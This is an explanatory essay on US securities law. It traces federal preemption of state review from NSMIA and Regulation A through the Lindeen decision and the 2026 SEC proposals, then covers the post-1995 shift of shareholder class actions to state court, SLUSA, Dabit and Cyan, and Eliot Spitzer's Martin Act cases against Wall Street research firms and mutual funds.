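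A 2010 financial reform bill from Senator Christopher Dodd would have returned a Rule 506 offering to state authority if the SEC failed to review its filing within 120 days. States would then have lost their power to review an offering only when the SEC reviewed it instead. Angel investors, who put their own money into startups, objected that young companies could not wait four months and then perhaps deal with many states as well. The Senate dropped the provision.

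In its place, the Dodd-Frank Act ordered the SEC to keep "bad actors" out of Rule 506 offerings. Under the rule the SEC adopted in 2013, a company cannot use the exemption if the company itself or any of its directors, executives, large shareholders, promoters or paid sales agents has certain securities convictions or regulatory orders on record. Orders from state regulators count, so a state's fraud case against one promoter can shut that person out of Rule 506 offerings nationwide. The bar is still a poor substitute for review, because companies have to check their own people and someone committing fraud for the first time has no record to find.

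### Regulation A and the cost of state review

Defenders of preemption reply that the costs of state review to small companies outweighed its protection of investors. Their best evidence comes from Regulation A, which the SEC created in 1936 as a cheaper alternative to full registration. States kept the power to review these offerings, and few companies used the exemption. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Lindeen v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2016), the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, reported in 2012 that the cost of complying with state law was one reason.

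The SEC has estimated filing and legal fees for all fifty states at roughly $130,000 to $170,000 for a Regulation A offering. PIABA, which quotes the figure, calls it immaterial to a multibillion-dollar fund. For a $5 million offering, it is 2.6% to 3.4% of the money raised, not counting delays or the risk that one state refuses the offering. The SEC's staff report found that a typical Regulation A issuer seeks investors in 43 states.

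Congress tried to revive Regulation A in the JOBS Act of 2012, a law meant to help small companies raise money. The act required the SEC to create a new class of exempt offerings of up to $50 million. An early version of the bill would have preempted state review of any such offering sold through a broker. Some members objected that state review was essential for such risky securities, and Congress removed the provision. The final law preempted state review only for securities sold on a national exchange or to a "qualified purchaser", and left the SEC to define that term.

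NASAA proposed that the states coordinate their reviews so that a company would face one set of requirements. Most commenters on the SEC's plan wanted some form of preemption instead. In March 2015 the SEC defined a qualified purchaser as "any person to whom securities are offered or sold" in a Tier 2 offering, which included people with no wealth or investing experience.

The SEC attached conditions to this. A Tier 2 company must provide audited accounts and file regular reports after the sale. Non-accredited buyers may spend no more than 10% of their annual income or net worth, whichever is greater. The SEC later raised the Tier 2 limit from $50 million to $75 million, which enlarged the covered category again.

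Tier 2 soon dominated Regulation A. Between June 2015 and the end of 2024, it accounted for 81% of SEC-qualified offerings and 93% of the money they sought. Companies probably valued avoiding state review, but Tier 2 also let them raise far more money, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of preemption.

Preemption also did not make Regulation A a large market. In the latest figures, companies raised $1.2 billion through it, about 0.3% of what they raised under Rule 506. If state review had been the main obstacle, removing it should have produced a bigger change. A company can still avoid both state and SEC review by selling privately to wealthier people.

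No one has measured how much money state review saved investors, so the claim that it cost more than it was worth is unproven. The cost figures are good evidence against sending a small company to dozens of reviewers, but much weaker evidence for eliminating review altogether, because a single federal review would also end the duplication.

### The states' lawsuit over Tier 2

The SEC at first shared the House and Senate committees' view that qualified purchasers should be wealthy or sophisticated. In 2001 it proposed limiting the term to accredited investors, and in 2007 it proposed an even narrower definition for one type of offering, but it adopted neither. The term remained undefined for nineteen years, until the SEC defined it to include all Tier 2 buyers.

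The chief securities regulators of Massachusetts and Montana sued, and the case was named after Montana's, Monica Lindeen. Courts at the time reviewed such disputes under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. Judges first asked whether the statute settled the question. If it did not, they accepted any reasonable reading by the agency, even one they would not have chosen.

The states argued that the word "qualified" has to exclude somebody. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously disagreed. Congress had told the SEC to define the term and had let it use different definitions for different securities, so the dictionary definition was not decisive. The panel also accepted that Tier 2's safeguards could make its buyers qualified.

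The court answered the objection that only Congress may preempt state law by saying that Congress had done so. Congress had decided that sales to qualified purchasers would be free of state review, and had left the SEC to "delineate the scope of state-law preemption" by defining "qualified purchaser". This is the most important part of the decision for any federal-state bargain, because it allows an agency to move the boundary of its own exclusive authority.

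The states' best evidence was the committee reports, which contained a promise that had reassured them in 1996 but was not in the Act. The court acknowledged that both committees had thought of qualified purchasers as people who could fend for themselves, but it would not use the reports to narrow a power that the statute granted broadly.

The states also criticized the safeguards, pointing out that a Tier 2 buyer could still lose 10% of their net worth and that the company did not have to check whether buyers had kept to the cap. The court found nothing in the law that required such a check.

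NASAA, supporting the states, argued that the SEC had almost no evidence about the costs of state review or of losing it. The judges replied that the data did not exist because so few companies had used Regulation A, and that they did not require the SEC "to measure the immeasurable". They found it sufficient that the SEC had explained its choice and considered both sides.

### Whether *Lindeen* survives the end of *Chevron*

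The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. But the Court said that earlier decisions upholding specific agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedent, so the Tier 2 definition is probably safe.

NASAA concedes this but argues that the reasoning in *Lindeen* no longer supports further expansion. It cites a 2025 Sixth Circuit decision that confined an old *Chevron* ruling to the agency order the ruling had upheld. PIABA also argues that *Lindeen* rested on deference that courts no longer give.

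They are right about part of the opinion. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the statute "unambiguously foreclosed" the SEC's definition, and a court can no longer uphold a definition on that basis alone. But the judges also relied on Congress's express instruction that the SEC define the term, and *Loper Bright* recognizes that Congress may give an agency that kind of power. A court then decides how far the power extends and whether the agency used it rationally.

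A court today could therefore still uphold the Tier 2 rule, but it would have to decide for itself whether "qualified" limits what the SEC may do, and the committee reports would probably carry more weight than they did in 2016. NASAA notes that the D.C. Circuit had rejected a health agency's "tortured" use of a power to define a statutory term even before *Loper Bright*. The SEC's position is strongest when it attaches protections to the offering, as it did in Tier 2, because those conditions give "qualified" some meaning.

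### The 2026 proposals

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed using the same power much more broadly, to treat anyone who buys in an SEC-registered offering as a qualified purchaser. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that exchange-listed securities are already exempt from state registration, so the change would matter for unlisted ones.

The largest beneficiaries would probably be unlisted real estate investment trusts (REITs) sold to the public, which own or finance property, and unlisted business development companies sold to the public, which invest in or lend to smaller businesses. According to NASAA, these REITs held about $169 billion at the end of 2025, and these business development companies held about $247 billion. Investors in both often find it hard to get their money out.

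In 1996, Congress left a category for larger unlisted companies out of NSMIA. The SEC would now create a broader one by rule. PIABA says the proposal has no conditions like those in Tier 2.

The SEC can argue that registered offerings, unlike Rule 506 offerings, come with full federal disclosure and the possibility of staff review. Nicholson reports in *SEC Proposes Federal Preemption of State Merit Review for Nontraded REITs* that the SEC presented the wider package as its biggest modernization of registered offerings in more than 20 years. Fund sponsors and distributors have long complained about having to satisfy state regulators as well. PIABA also concedes that in 1996 the House committee expected the qualified-purchaser exemption to apply to registered offerings, though only for sophisticated buyers.

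The states answer that disclosure is only part of what protects investors in other products. A listed company must meet its exchange's rules on matters such as independent directors, and a mutual fund must obey federal limits on borrowing and self-dealing. State merit rules provide similar protections for unlisted funds. Since January 2026, for example, NASAA's guidelines for REITs have capped what an unaccredited investor may put into such funds at 10% of liquid net worth. PIABA says no federal rule sets a comparable limit. The SEC acknowledged that merit review may offer protections that its staff's review does not.

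NASAA's main example is United Development Funding, a Texas real-estate business. Between 2006 and 2014, the SEC registered several of its offerings, while Ohio's regulators saw warning signs in the documents and refused to register them. NASAA says the business proved to be a Ponzi scheme that harmed about 30,000 investors, none of them in Ohio, and cites an Ohio report that put the money taken at $960 million. The comparison is unusually direct because both regulators could have stopped the same offerings, but it does not show how many sound offerings the states turned away.

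The SEC may also have less capacity to review these offerings. NASAA cites a March 2026 report by Congress's auditors, which found that the agency had lost about 18% of its staff in the previous fiscal year. The division that reviews company disclosures lost 58 positions, or 14%, and one supervisor told the auditors that a manager had cut their team's review goals by 20%.

Digital assets are the other area of expansion. On August 18, 2026, the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, which would create exemptions for companies that sell crypto tokens to raise money. One would let a startup raise up to $5 million over four years. A larger one would allow up to $75 million a year. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) describes the larger exemption as modeled on Regulation A.

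The proposal would again override state registration through a new definition of "qualified purchaser" (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes New “Regulation Crypto Assets”*). The override would cover later trading in the tokens as well as the original sale, although states could still prosecute fraud (Latham & Watkins, *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings*, 2026). State regulators and watchdog groups asked the SEC to withdraw the plan, while the crypto industry asked for higher fundraising limits (Law360, *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Draws State Outcry, Industry Ideas*). In late November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen urged the SEC to withdraw two crypto measures that they said would weaken investor protection (Ishtiaque, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*, 2026).

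Congress may enlarge the category directly. The CLARITY Act, whose House text appears in the Congressional Record (2025), would set rules for digital-asset markets. It would treat a "digital commodity" as a covered security, according to CryptoSlate's *Washington’s new crypto bill would strip states of power*. The Senate left for its August 2026 recess without passing its version, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 14* (2026). A smaller bill, the Restoring the Secondary Trading Market Act, would preempt state rules on the resale of Regulation A securities. Crowdfund Insider's *NASAA Wants to Stop Non Exchange Secondary Trading Under Reg A* reported that NASAA opposes the bill and doubts that preemption would increase trading much.

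NASAA has said it would accept digital assets as covered securities if Congress added a savings clause that clearly preserved the states' fraud powers, according to AltsWire's *NASAA Highlights Concerns About Digital Commodity Intermediaries Act*. It is more worried about giving the SEC open-ended discretion. In May 2026, when it urged a vote against the CLARITY Act as then drafted, NASAA (2026) warned that the SEC could use broad powers to grant exemptions to extend preemption "beyond what Congress intends".

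There is a reasonable case for letting the SEC adjust the boundary. Congress seldom revisits securities law, and markets change faster than statutes. The SEC can also attach conditions to preemption that fit a particular kind of offering, as it did with Tier 2's cap on how much investors can spend. It must publish its proposals and take comments, and a later commission can reverse a mistake.

The SEC bears little of the cost of ending state review for a whole class of offerings. It doesn't have to add examiners, and it can cite lower costs for companies while investors take the losses from missed frauds. A legislature that gives a federal agency this kind of power, including the power to change coverage thresholds in an AI law, should write limits into the statute and make preemption depend on a federal review that actually takes place.

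## Shareholder class actions that moved to state court

NSMIA divided work between federal and state officials but did not address lawsuits that investors bring against companies. While Congress was finishing the Act in 1996, investors' lawyers were already filing in state courts to avoid a different federal law, passed in December 1995.

Most large shareholder suits are class actions, in which one or a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought a stock while the company was allegedly lying about it. Before 1996, lawyers filed nearly all such suits against public companies in federal court. They relied mainly on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which bans fraud in the purchase or sale of securities, and only federal courts can hear claims under it. State fraud laws played a secondary role, as Perino explains in *Fraud and Federalism* (1998).

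### What the 1995 Act changed

Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 over President Clinton's veto. Technology companies, accountants and securities firms had complained that lawyers sued whenever a share price fell sharply, whether or not anyone had lied. These suits then moved to discovery, where each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. The head of Adaptec, a technology company, told a Senate hearing that the company had handed over 1,500 boxes of documents at a cost of about $1.5 million. Companies often settled weak cases early to avoid such costs.

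The Act made it harder for investors to reach discovery. A complaint must now allege specific facts that create a "strong inference" that the defendant acted with the required state of mind, which was at least recklessness in every federal appeals court that had ruled on the point by 1995. If the defendant moves to dismiss, discovery stops until the judge rules. Investors therefore need good evidence of what executives knew before seeing the company's internal papers. The Act also protected many forecasts that later proved wrong, such as those accompanied by meaningful warnings.

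Clinton supported the aim of ending frivolous suits but objected to "closing the courthouse door on investors who have legitimate claims", as quoted in the SEC's *Report to the President and the Congress on the First Year* (1997).

Most of the new rules applied only in federal court, and the Act did not expressly displace state fraud law. A lawyer could plead the same facts under a state statute, in a state court that had no strong-inference rule and would probably allow discovery. The lawyer could also file in both courts and use the state case to get documents for the federal one. Perino cites a dispute involving the software company Symantec, in which investors filed their federal complaint only after substantial discovery in state court. Three technology companies asked a California appeals court to halt discovery, and the court called their argument about evasion "irrelevant" because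 existing law allowed a "dual-track litigation strategy".

### How far the filings shifted

Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, and Michael Perino, his colleague at Stanford, tracked the suits. Their *Securities Litigation Reform* (1997) covered the Act's first year, and Perino later extended the count to mid-1997. The figures below are numbers of companies sued, because several law firms often sue the same company over the same events.

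| Where investors sued | 1996 | January to June 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court only | 80 | 73 |
| Both federal and state court | 30 | 10 |
| State court only | 40 | 14 |
| Total | 150 | 97 |

In 1996, 70 companies faced a class action in state court, 59 of them publicly traded. For 1992 to 1994, Perino found between one and four state class actions a year alleging fraud in publicly traded securities. The total volume of litigation changed much less. Investors sued an average of 176 companies a year in federal court from 1991 to 1995, and in 1997 they were on pace to sue about 194 in federal and state courts combined.

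Estimates of the increase vary because nobody kept a complete record of state filings. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse found an average of 16 a year before the Act, a figure raised by including suits over limited partnerships. By its count, state filings rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, which is a substantial increase but much smaller than Perino's.

### Evasion or a legitimate second forum

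Perino concluded that lawyers were mostly trying to avoid the 1995 Act. One piece of evidence is how far the stock had fallen around the end of the alleged fraud period. The average fall was 28.6% in 71 federal cases from 1996, but 19.3% in 20 cases filed only in state court, almost exactly the average for federal cases before the Act. Lawyers seemed to be taking the cases with the largest drops to federal court and the rest to state court.

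The SEC's staff found more direct evidence when they read 55 state complaints. More than half made essentially the same allegations as a complaint the same law firm had filed in federal court, according to Levitt (1997), in *The Implementation of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995*. A firm has little reason to file the same case twice unless the second court offers an advantage the first does not, and some observers told the SEC that the advantage was discovery.

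But investors also had legitimate reasons to sue in state court. Congress had deliberately preserved state fraud laws when it wrote the federal ones. Some states let investors sue the accountants and lawyers who had helped with a fraud, which the Supreme Court had ruled out under Rule 10b-5 in 1994. Some allowed non-unanimous jury verdicts. Of the 55 suits in the SEC's sample, 51 were filed in a state where the company had incorporated or had its main office, so lawyers were not searching nationwide for a sympathetic judge. Perino accepts that choosing the better court for a client is not improper.

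Levitt also pointed to another possible cause, an early 1996 Supreme Court ruling that a settlement in state court could extinguish federal fraud claims over the same events. The ruling made state class actions more attractive to both sides, and Levitt thought filings might have risen even without the 1995 Act. Perino doubted that the ruling explained much, because so many companies were sued only in state court and had no federal class action to extinguish.

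The shift may also have been fading. One consulting firm found that state filings in 1997 had fallen back to roughly their pre-Act level. Arizona, Montana and Ohio had passed their own versions of the federal reforms. Perino suggested that lawyers might have been holding back to avoid provoking Congress, which is possible but hard to test.

The evidence of evasion is convincing for the duplicate suits but weaker for suits that investors filed only in state court. A smaller fall in the share price doesn't show that a company told the truth, and 20 cases is a small sample. The investors in those suits were using a state's own law of fraud, which Congress had chosen not to change. An order halting discovery in duplicate cases would have dealt with the clearest abuse. In April 1997 the SEC's staff recommended no legislation, and Levitt said in October that the bills then before Congress went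 beyond the problems the agency had identified.

### The 1998 repair

*The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998* (1998), a Senate Banking Committee report, acknowledged objections that the bill was an affront to federalism but gave more weight to efficient national markets. The committee relied on an argument from California's own securities regulator, Keith Bishop, that a company cannot control where investors trade its shares after it goes public, so one state with unusually costly litigation can impose those costs on companies everywhere. The House approved the final bill by 319 to 82 in October 1998 (Voteview, *105th Congress > House > Vote 1147*).

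The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars private parties from bringing certain class actions under state law in state or federal court. The ban applies if the suit seeks damages for more than 50 people and alleges a false statement, an omission or manipulation "in connection with the purchase or sale" of a covered security. A defendant can move such a suit from state to federal court, where the judge must dismiss it.

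The drafters expected lawyers to look for a way around this too, so they treated a group of separate lawsuits as one class action if the cases were in the same court, raised common questions and proceeded together.

Congress borrowed the term "covered security" from NSMIA but used only the categories for listed securities and mutual funds. An investor in a private placement under Rule 506 can therefore still join a class action under state law, even though state regulators can't review the offering.

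The 1998 Act preserved several kinds of case:

- An individual investor, or a group of up to 50, can still sue under state law.
- States, local governments and their pension plans can sue on their own behalf, or together in a class made up only of such bodies.
- Shareholders can bring some class actions under the law of the state where the company incorporated, mainly over mergers and shareholder votes. The SEC had asked for this exception because courts in Delaware had built up expertise in such disputes.
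- State securities commissions, and any office "performing like functions", can still investigate and bring enforcement actions.

The last of these protects state attorneys general who enforce their state's securities law, as New York's does. The ban on class actions covers only private parties, so it would not have applied to an attorney general anyway. The Act also let federal judges halt discovery in a private state case to protect a federal one. This fix was narrower than the ban, and the evidence supported it best.

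### *Dabit*: investors who held on to their shares

In 2002 New York's attorney general began investigating whether Merrill Lynch had published biased stock research to please its investment-banking clients. Private suits soon followed, including one under Oklahoma law by Shadi Dabit, a former Merrill Lynch broker, on behalf of brokers who had relied on the research. After a judge ruled that the 1998 Act barred any claim based on buying shares, Dabit rewrote the complaint to cover brokers who had kept shares they would otherwise have sold.

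In 1975 the Supreme Court had limited private suits under Rule 10b-5 to buyers and sellers, so federal law gave these "holders" no right to damages. A federal appeals court reasoned that the 1998 Act did not apply to their claims, because Congress had meant to send investors to federal court and these investors had no case to bring there.

In *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith, Inc. v. Dabit* (2006), the Supreme Court disagreed 8–0, holding that a fraud is "in connection with" a purchase or sale if it coincides with a securities transaction, even when someone other than the plaintiff made the trade. Courts had already given the phrase that meaning under Rule 10b-5 when Congress copied it into the 1998 Act. The justices added that it would be odd to exempt suits by holders from the Act, since they considered those suits especially open to abuse.

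The Court said that the Act did not abolish any state claim, because Dabit or any small group of brokers could still sue under Oklahoma law. This is legally correct but matters little to someone who would have to pay a lawyer to recover a few hundred dollars. Levitt had told Congress that class actions were often the only practical remedy for small investors. The Court's answer to the charge that it was destroying an established remedy was stronger, because Dabit's side could find only one class action with such claims from before the 1998 Act.

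### *Cyan*: federal claims in state court

The Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue in federal or state court over false statements in offering documents, and it generally prevents the defendant from moving a state case to federal court. Pension funds and other investors who had bought shares in the initial public offering of Cyan, a telecommunications company, sued it under the Act in a California state court after the share price fell.

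Cyan argued that the 1998 Act had ended this choice for large class actions because it had added the words "except as provided in section 16 with respect to covered class actions" to the 1933 Act's grant of power to state courts. But the ban in section 16 covers only class actions based on state law, and these investors were suing under a federal statute.

In *Cyan, Inc. v. Beaver County Employees Retirement Fund* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the investors. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the 1998 Act "did nothing to strip state courts of their longstanding jurisdiction" over such cases, as quoted in Cooley PubCo's *SCOTUS upholds state court jurisdiction over 33 Act claims* (2018). The 1998 Act also did not let defendants move them to federal court. The investors could therefore avoid the 1995 Act's procedural reforms, which apply only in federal court, according to Justia's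 *Cyan, Inc. v. Beaver County Employees Retirement Fund* (2018). The 1995 Act's substantive changes apply in both state and federal court.

This is a strange result for a statute meant to stop lawyers from escaping those reforms. In 1998 the House committee had said the solution was to make federal court "the exclusive venue for securities fraud class action litigation", but Congress did not put that rule in the Act. The justices had relied on the Act's purpose in *Dabit* to read its words broadly, but in *Cyan* they would not use that purpose to add a rule Congress had left out. Mann (2018), in *Justices affirm continued authority of state courts over securities class actions*, recalled that the justices had complained at oral argument about the "gibberish" in the statute, and took the decision as a message that Congress must speak plainly.

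Lawyers changed their filings based on how they expected the Supreme Court to rule. California class actions that challenged offering documents without making a Rule 10b-5 claim fell from 18 in 2016 to seven in 2017, the year the Court agreed to hear *Cyan*, according to Grundfest, Aganin and Schertler's *After Cyan Potential Trends in Section 11 Litigation*. In the year after the decision, investors filed 26 suits in state courts nationwide over offering documents, up from ten the year before.

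*Cyan*'s investors could legitimately sue in state court because Congress had given them that option in 1933 and never clearly withdrawn it. A statute that divides authority only between regulators leaves the powers of courts and juries unchanged. If Congress also wants to limit private suits, it has to specify which claims it is barring and in which courts.

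## The Wall Street research cases of 2001 to 2003

Shadi Dabit's lawsuit followed an investigation that Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, opened in 2001 into whether Merrill Lynch's stock analysts believed the advice they published. By April 2003, ten of the largest American investment firms had agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and reorganize their research departments. Spitzer began with a state fraud law that NSMIA's savings clause had left in force, and used it to change how a national industry worked.

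### Why the Martin Act is easier to use

New York's blue sky law, the Martin Act, dates from 1921. It bans a broad range of deceit involving securities, and only the attorney general can enforce it, as Justice Ritter explained in a New York court opinion.

The attorney general does not have to prove the defendant's state of mind. In *State v Rachmani Corp*, a case about a landlord's notice to tenants during the conversion of an apartment building into a cooperative, New York's highest court held that the state need not allege an intent to deceive. Anyone who sues under Rule 10b-5, including the SEC, generally has to show at least recklessness, although the SEC can also use some narrower federal provisions that cover carelessness. New York must still show that a misleading omission was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, a test the court adopted from federal law.

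This difference matters a lot in a case about opinions, because a "buy" rating is hard to prove false and an analyst can always claim to have meant it. Under the Martin Act, Spitzer could argue that Merrill had left out something investors needed to know, such as the analysts' interest in winning banking fees, without having to prove that anyone had set out to cheat them.

The act also gives the attorney general broad powers to investigate. The New York General Business Law's *Investigation by attorney-general* section lets the office open an inquiry "either upon complaint or otherwise", so the office doesn't have to wait for a victim to come forward. Before suing, the attorney general can ask a judge to order testimony and documents, and set out evidence in that request. Spitzer included Merrill's emails in such a request, so the public read them long before any trial.

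He could also threaten criminal charges. Izant reports in *Mens Rea and the Martin Act* a consensus that a person can commit the misdemeanor version of the offense without guilty intent, and considers this a major problem with the statute. A financial firm may not survive an indictment even if a jury later acquits it. In the spring of 2002, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was losing its clients after a federal indictment.

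Before Spitzer took office, New York was already using the law regularly. Kaufmann and Scholl (2010), in *Criminal Prosecution Under New York State's Martin Act*, write that by the early 1990s its targets included large institutions as well as small frauds. Spitzer's innovation was to use it to change how a leading firm did business.

### Merrill Lynch's emails

Merrill's analysts rated companies' stocks for the public, while its investment bankers earned fees for arranging mergers and share sales for those companies. A company that got a poor rating might take its banking business elsewhere. The World Socialist Web Site (2002), a partisan outlet, reported that in the year to November 2000 Merrill's Internet research group took part in banking deals that brought in about $115 million.

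On April 8, 2002, after a ten-month investigation, Spitzer accused the group of recommending stocks to win favor with the companies it covered, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). His main evidence was email. Henry Blodget, who led the group, had called the advertising company 24/7 Media "a piece of shit" while Merrill was telling customers to accumulate its shares. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Stock analysts focus of probe* quotes other messages describing recommended stocks as a "disaster" and a "dog". InternetNews' *New York AG Hits Merrill on ‘Tainted’ Advice* quotes a senior analyst who wrote that the idea of independence from the bankers was "a big lie".

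A prosecutor had picked these messages, and Merrill at first said he had taken them out of context. But on April 26 its chief executive, David Komansky, apologized for emails that he said fell "far short of our professional standards", CNN/Money (2002) reported. By then Merrill had already agreed to an interim deal, described in CNN/Money's *Merrill agrees to disclosure* (2002), to list on its website the banking fees it received from every company its analysts covered.

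Merrill settled on May 21 for $100 million, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to stop rewarding its 800 analysts for helping to win banking business (Clendenning, 2002, *Merrill Lynch reaches settlement*). The legal news service Out-Law lists further terms, including a committee to review every new or changed stock rating and a monitor to check the firm's compliance for a year.

New York's agreement became a national one because Merrill offered it to the other states. CNN (2002) reported that New York would receive $48 million of the $100 million settlement and the other states would share the rest. According to Gormley's *Merrill Lynch to pay $100 million to settle charges*, those states had to accept the agreement to be paid. The Idaho Department of Finance's *Settlement Agreement* (2002) mentions an investigation by Idaho but relies on the case New York had filed. A state that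 wanted different terms would have had to give up its share of the money and build its own case.

The deal did less for investors who had lost money on Merrill's advice. It left them to seek compensation through private arbitration, where each would have to prove a claim.

### The settlement with ten firms

Spitzer had subpoenaed several other large firms in April. The SEC, the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) then joined the states in a common investigation. The SEC (2002) announced an agreement in principle on December 20, and the regulators completed it on April 28, 2003. The settlement total was $1,387.5 million, according to the regulators' joint press release, *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (SEC 2003).

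| Payment | Amount | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties and surrendered profits from the nine firms other than Merrill | $775 million | Half to a fund for the firms' customers, half to the states |
| Merrill's 2002 settlement | $100 million | The states |
| Independent research | $432.5 million | Research for customers from outside firms |
| Investor education | $80 million | $52.5 million to a national fund, $27.5 million to state regulators |

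Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, owed the most, at $400 million. Merrill and Credit Suisse First Boston each owed $200 million, and Merrill's total included the earlier $100 million. The regulators accused these three firms of issuing fraudulent research and charged the others with lesser violations, such as exaggerated claims or undisclosed payments for research. The firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

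The settlement also set detailed rules for how the ten firms would run their research:

- The firms had to separate their research and banking departments physically, and senior management had to set the research budget without advice from the bankers.
- Analysts' pay could not depend on banking revenue, even indirectly, and bankers could not take part in evaluating them.
- Analysts could no longer help pitch for banking business or market a share offering to investors.
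- For five years, each firm had to supply its customers with research from at least three independent firms, chosen by an independent consultant.
- Each firm had to publish its analysts' past ratings and price targets, so that investors could see how good the advice had been.

In a separate voluntary agreement, the ten firms restricted "spinning", the practice of giving executives shares in sought-after initial public offerings to win their companies' business.

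These terms read like an agency's rulebook, but regulators and ten firms negotiated them in private. If the SEC had written them as a rule, it would have had to publish a proposal, take comments and perhaps defend its reasoning in court. A federal judge reviewed the SEC's part of the settlement and approved it in October 2003, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*. The terms legally bound only the firms that signed, but those firms dominated the business.

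The 2003 settlement is a weaker example of one state making national policy than the Merrill agreement of the year before, because the SEC, the stock exchange and the NASD all signed it. Christine Bruenn, NASAA's president, called the settlement "a model for state-federal regulatory cooperation". But without the Merrill case, the other firms would have had much less reason to negotiate.

### What the SEC had known

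The SEC knew about analysts' conflicts of interest before Spitzer released the emails in April 2002, although *Wall Street and the states*, an editorial in the Ohio newspaper The Vindicator, said the agency had "snoozed" while he acted. In July 2001 its acting chair, Laura Unger, told a House subcommittee that SEC staff had examined nine firms and found that investment bankers influenced analysts' bonuses at most of them. The SEC had also published a warning to investors about the conflicts. In February 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and the NASD proposed new rules for analysts, which the SEC approved in May.

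Still, the SEC had brought no fraud case against a major bank over its research. Investment Executive's *New York attorney general turns up heat on Wall Street* quotes an April 2002 Wall Street Journal article as saying that federal lawmakers and regulators had made "little headway" over the previous year. The SEC's announcement dates the joint investigation to April 2002, the month Spitzer filed his application. NASAA (2002) said the evidence from New York had helped prompt inquiries by the SEC and other regulators, and the timing supports that.

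The SEC had treated the conflict as a problem to solve with better rules and disclosure. Spitzer looked for proof that particular analysts had misled investors, and he found it in their email. Once the SEC had the same evidence, it charged Merrill and Blodget under federal law, as its *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003) describes. The SEC therefore already had the legal authority to act, and the states contributed the investigation that found the evidence.

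This is a good argument for letting more than one government investigate the same firms, but a less convincing one for letting any one of them decide how those firms should be organized.

### The charge of policymaking by settlement

Spitzer answered to New York's voters, but the Merrill agreement governed how the firm advised customers everywhere, including people in Ohio who could not vote him out if they disliked its terms. *State Enforcement of National Policy* (Rose 2013) describes the long-standing argument that giving states and the federal government the same enforcement powers can waste money, distort national policy and make it unclear which officials are accountable. A second state could also have demanded terms that conflicted with New York's, leaving a firm to run one national research department under several sets of rules.

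In May 2003 Republican lawmakers criticized Spitzer for not using any of New York's share of the global settlement to repay investors, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. On May 21, Representative Richard Baker of Louisiana introduced H.R. 2179, a bill to strengthen the SEC's enforcement powers. As introduced, it would also have forced states to send money from large settlements to a federal fund for investors.

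On July 10, the House subcommittee responsible for securities, which Baker chaired, added a much broader limit on the states to the *Securities Fraud Deterrence and Investor Restitution Act of 2003*. Section 8(b) extended NSMIA's ceiling on state requirements for brokers to cover disclosure and conflicts of interest, and applied that ceiling to any state "judgment" or "agreement". A settlement like Merrill's would have been unlawful unless federal rules already required the same changes or the SEC had made an exception.

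Section 8(b) said that states could still investigate and prosecute fraud. In the Las Vegas Sun's *SEC moves to expand investor rights*, Baker argued that the bill put no limits on such cases and would only prevent fifty different sets of structural reforms. *State, Federal Regulators Spar about Authority over Securities Issues* reports that he also saw the bill as a natural extension of the existing limits on state legislatures. This argument is serious, because if Congress has barred state legislatures from setting a rule for brokers, it seems odd that an attorney general can get the same rule by threatening to prosecute.

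But Section 8(b) went much further than industry-wide reforms. In NASAA's *States Urge Congress to Reconsider Proposal That Weakens Investor Protection* (2003), Bruenn objected that it would stop states from fitting a remedy to the misconduct in a particular case. If a state had caught a small brokerage hiding its commissions from retired customers, it could have fined the firm but might not have been able to require fuller disclosure in future, even with the firm's consent. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Response to House Subcommittee Mark-Up of SEC Civil Enforcement Authority Bill* (2003), Barbara Roper called the clause a "poison pill" in an otherwise good bill. A narrower clause could have barred terms meant to govern a whole industry and left the states these ordinary remedies.

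The dispute stalled the bill that summer. In February 2004 Michael Oxley, the Republican who chaired the full committee, removed Section 8(b), as Government Executive's *House panel votes to strengthen SEC in fighting investor fraud* (2004) reported. The committee replaced it with a joint study of how the SEC and the states could cooperate better. At the request of Barney Frank, the senior Democrat, the states could choose whether to take part. The committee reported the amended bill favorably to the House (House Committee on Financial Services, *Securities Fraud Deterrence and Investor Restitution Act of 2004*, 2004), but it never became law.

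The clause failed partly because of its timing. Baker's subcommittee adopted it less than three months after the global settlement, so Spitzer could say that Republicans were protecting banks that had just paid more than a billion dollars over tainted research. The clause also endangered a bill that the states otherwise supported. Before the full committee voted, Spitzer uncovered another scandal that the SEC had missed.

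### Mutual funds and auction-rate securities

In September 2003 Spitzer announced a $40 million settlement with Canary Capital, a hedge fund. Canary had allegedly made deals with mutual-fund companies and brokers that let it trade in ways ordinary investors could not. In late trading, for example, it bought fund shares after the market closed but paid that day's price, so it could profit from news released after the close at the expense of the fund's other shareholders. The SEC and other states opened their own investigations, and the SEC soon proposed new rules for funds.

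A later settlement intensified the dispute over policymaking. In December 2003 Alliance Capital, a fund manager, agreed with Spitzer to cut its fees by about $350 million over five years. The SEC settled its own case against the firm but refused to take part in the fee cut, because it did not think a regulator should set prices through an enforcement case. States could no longer review mutual funds' registrations, but Spitzer was now negotiating what some funds charged. Enforcing the existing rules against late trading created no new policy. The fee cut is harder to defend, because excessive fees were not the fraud that Spitzer had uncovered.

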